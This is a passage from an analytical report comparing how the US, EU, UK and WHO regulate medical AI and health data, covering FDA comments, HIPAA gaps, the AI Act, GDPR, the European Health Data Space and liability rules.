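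MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites one exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the result under a clinician's supervision.

### Comments from industry, clinicians and patients

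The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two scales as a guide to evidence. It opposes using them as a new classification system, because a small difference in how a maker describes a product could lead to very different obligations. It also wants worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same product at the same point on the scales.

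The Chamber also objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. That distinction is sound, but the FDA's concern that patients are less able to check an answer is also valid, as the British trial of chatbots with members of the public showed.

Provider groups want developers held responsible for the safety and performance of their AI tools, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth group, also asked for manufacturer accountability, along with change plans and joint federal and state trial schemes (Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In 2025, the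 American Medical Association called for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

In late 2025, hospitals and manufacturers commented on monitoring in reply to an earlier FDA request. The hospital association wanted any new rules to cover only medical devices, not the decision support that the law exempts, and warned against heavy burdens on hospitals, according to 24x7 Magazine. The device makers' association AdvaMed opposed new universal monitoring rules, arguing that they would duplicate existing ones (Healthcare Dive). If both got their way, neither hospitals nor manufacturers would have a new duty to monitor a sepsis score that counted as exempt.

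Patients also commented on the August paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The National Health Council, a coalition that represents patient organisations, had argued in reply to an earlier FDA document that rules should prioritise safety, consistent performance and public trust. Patients and clinicians may want different rules. For example, a rule that shields doctors from liability for AI errors helps an injured patient only if the developer has to pay instead.

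### What HIPAA covers and what it omits

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to insurers, billing clearinghouses, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and their contractors. It lets them use records for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient. Patients have a right to see and copy their records, but they cannot sue under HIPAA.

HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the data. A hospital that feeds a patient's results into a sepsis score has to protect them. If the patient downloads the same results and uploads them to a chatbot, HIPAA does not cover the uploaded copy, and the chatbot company's promises become her main protection. Healthcare Brew (2023) notes that HIPAA also leaves out patient data that certain health apps collect. The FTC can act if a company breaks its promises, as it did with GoodRx and BetterHelp, and its breach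 rule for health apps treats sharing data without the user's permission as a breach.

Some states go further than federal law. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, requires consent to collect or share health data beyond what a requested service needs, and a signed authorisation to sell it. The act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, such as a pregnancy guessed from purchases, and it lets residents sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law, but residents cannot sue under it. California extended its medical confidentiality law to reproductive health apps in 2024, partly closing the gap that weakened the claim against Flo. New York's governor vetoed a broad health privacy bill in December 2025.

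AdvaMed, a medical technology trade association, recommends changing HIPAA to include AI model development in the definition of "health care operations" and to loosen the rules on removing identifiers. These changes would make it easier to train models on complete records, including those of groups missing from smaller datasets. They would also allow developers to train on these records without patients' permission, and a model can memorise some of the records it trains on.

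### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above, so an independent organisation (a notified body) must review it before sale. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that scores sepsis risk would probably fall in one of the two highest classes, IIb or III. A hospital may build and use its own software without this review under certain conditions. Wellness products are outside device law, and whether the law covers a general chatbot depends on the purpose its maker states.

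The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including medical AI that needs review by a notified body. The maker must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documents, build in logging and human oversight, and meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. European developers have often lacked a clear legal basis for the kind of test that exposed bias in the spending-based algorithm.

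These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems sold before the new dates will not have to meet the duties unless their makers significantly change the design. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the Act's direct requirements and regulating their AI through medical device law. Supporters see this as removing duplicate paperwork, while critics fear it will weaken the AI requirements.

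### GDPR and the European Health Data Space

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to hospitals, smartwatch makers and chatbot companies alike when they handle personal data. Using health data requires extra justification, such as explicit consent, medical care or research with safeguards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the extra protection can cover sensitive facts that someone could infer from ordinary data. People can see their data, correct it and in some cases have it erased.

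GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A hospital whose staff almost always followed an AI system's score might face the same argument, though no court has settled the point for medicine.

The European Health Data Space, a law that came into force in March 2025, regulates the secondary use of health data. From March 2029, hospitals and other data holders must supply many kinds of health data, including data from wellness apps, to researchers and companies that obtain a permit.

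1. An applicant asks a national health data access body for data for an approved purpose, which can include training and testing medical AI.
2. The body checks the purpose and issues a permit.
3. Data holders supply the records without names, or as anonymous totals where those are enough.
4. The applicant works inside a secure environment and can take out only anonymous results.

The law forbids using the data for advertising, for decisions that harm a person, or for setting insurance terms. The fourth step would have blocked the kind of download that led to UK Biobank records appearing for sale, if staff had checked what data was being taken out. Some types of data, such as genetic data, will follow in 2031.

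People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse that choice. Opting out does not affect permits already issued, and countries may override it for some public purposes, such as responding to serious health threats. Because the scheme assumes consent unless someone objects, it should produce more complete data than one that asks for consent first, but it depends on people knowing that it exists.

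An approved model may itself count as personal data. The EU's data protection authorities advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Developers will therefore have to test whether a model has memorised personal data before they remove it from the secure environment.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still works under regulations from 2002, which leave much medical software in Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. Manufacturers can also sell devices with an EU mark in Great Britain. Since June 2025, they have had to monitor their devices more closely after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI. Its AI Airlock scheme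 lets companies test difficult products with the regulator.

The National Health Service also requires the supplier of an IT system to identify hazards and write a safety case, under the standard DCB0129. Under DCB0160, the hospital must do the same for its use of the system. Each must have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. These standards cover software whether or not it is a medical device, so a sepsis score not regulated as a device would still need a safety case. They do not cover a chatbot that a patient uses at home.

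NHS guidance from 2025 treats AI scribes that summarise consultations as medical devices, while US makers commonly sell them as administrative tools. The UK has kept its own version of GDPR, and patients in England can opt out of having their confidential records used for research and planning.

### WHO guidance and importing countries

WHO published ethical principles for health AI in 2021, regulatory advice in 2023 and guidance on large generative models in 2024, none of which is binding. It recommends independent audits after release, with results broken down by age, race and disability, and asks governments to assign a regulator to approve health AI.

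Many countries import systems that were tested elsewhere. Their regulators can save time by relying on a decision from the FDA or a European body, which WHO encourages where resources are short. But that decision covers a foreign population and foreign working practices. Few FDA summaries for AI devices describe the demographics of the people tested, so a regulator in Nairobi or Dhaka often could not tell whether they resembled its own patients. A sensible compromise is to accept the foreign review of the software's design and require a silent trial in local clinics.

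Penda went further by running a randomised trial of an American model in its Kenyan clinics, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines.

### The regimes compared

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | Most AI devices need only match an existing one | Independent review of most medical software | Maker certifies much of its own software; the NHS requires a safety case |
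| Monitoring | Incident reports, with extra duties for some devices | Surveillance plan from the maker; AI Act duties for hospitals from 2028 | Surveillance by the maker; hazard log in NHS hospitals |
| Human oversight | Software can avoid device law if a professional can review its basis | Hospitals must assign competent supervisors from 2028 | A clinical safety officer approves the safety case |
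| Data rights | Depend on who holds the data and on the state | Follow the data | Follow the data |
| Liability | State courts, mostly for negligence or defective products | Strict liability for defective software | Negligence; unclear whether product law covers software |

A new EU directive covering software and AI sold from 9 December 2026 will widen Europe's advantage on liability. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If software misreads a sensor trend and a patient is harmed, for example, the patient would not need to find the faulty line of code. The maker also remains liable for faults that its later updates introduce. Claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on each country's law.

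In the United States, the strictest review of a device can limit a patient's right to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that people generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a device that has passed the FDA's full premarket approval, although they usually can if it came through the 510(k) route. The discussion paper raises another liability problem. The FDA is considering comparing generative AI with an average clinician, and Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how this would fit with liability for harm. A device could match an average doctor overall and still make errors that no competent doctor would make.

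### Delay and exposure

The Chamber warns that badly designed rules would delay useful tools and discourage investment. Such delays can seriously harm patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a year's delay in a programme that screens 100,000 women would postpone the detection of about 140 cancers, although some of these might never have caused illness. Small companies are least able to afford studies, which can leave the market to large ones. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the EU or the UK at launch, though regulation may not have been the reason.

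The evidence for stricter rules is equally concrete. Hundreds of hospitals installed version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, which no regulator had reviewed, before outside researchers showed how many cases it missed. People who give their health records to a chatbot have even less protection, because no hospital committee tests it for them and most US states have no privacy law written to cover this.

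The argument against delay is strongest for products like the breast-screening software, which had a large randomised trial behind it, so waiting for more paperwork would have withheld a known benefit. The sepsis model had no such evidence, which makes it a better example of why testing should come first. A silent trial at a few hospitals would have taken months and exposed the model's weakness before staff began to rely on it. Rules that scale with risk, as the FDA proposes, can treat the two differently, but only if they cover the product. The American exemptions for decision support and wellness products are decided before anyone measures how often the software is wrong.
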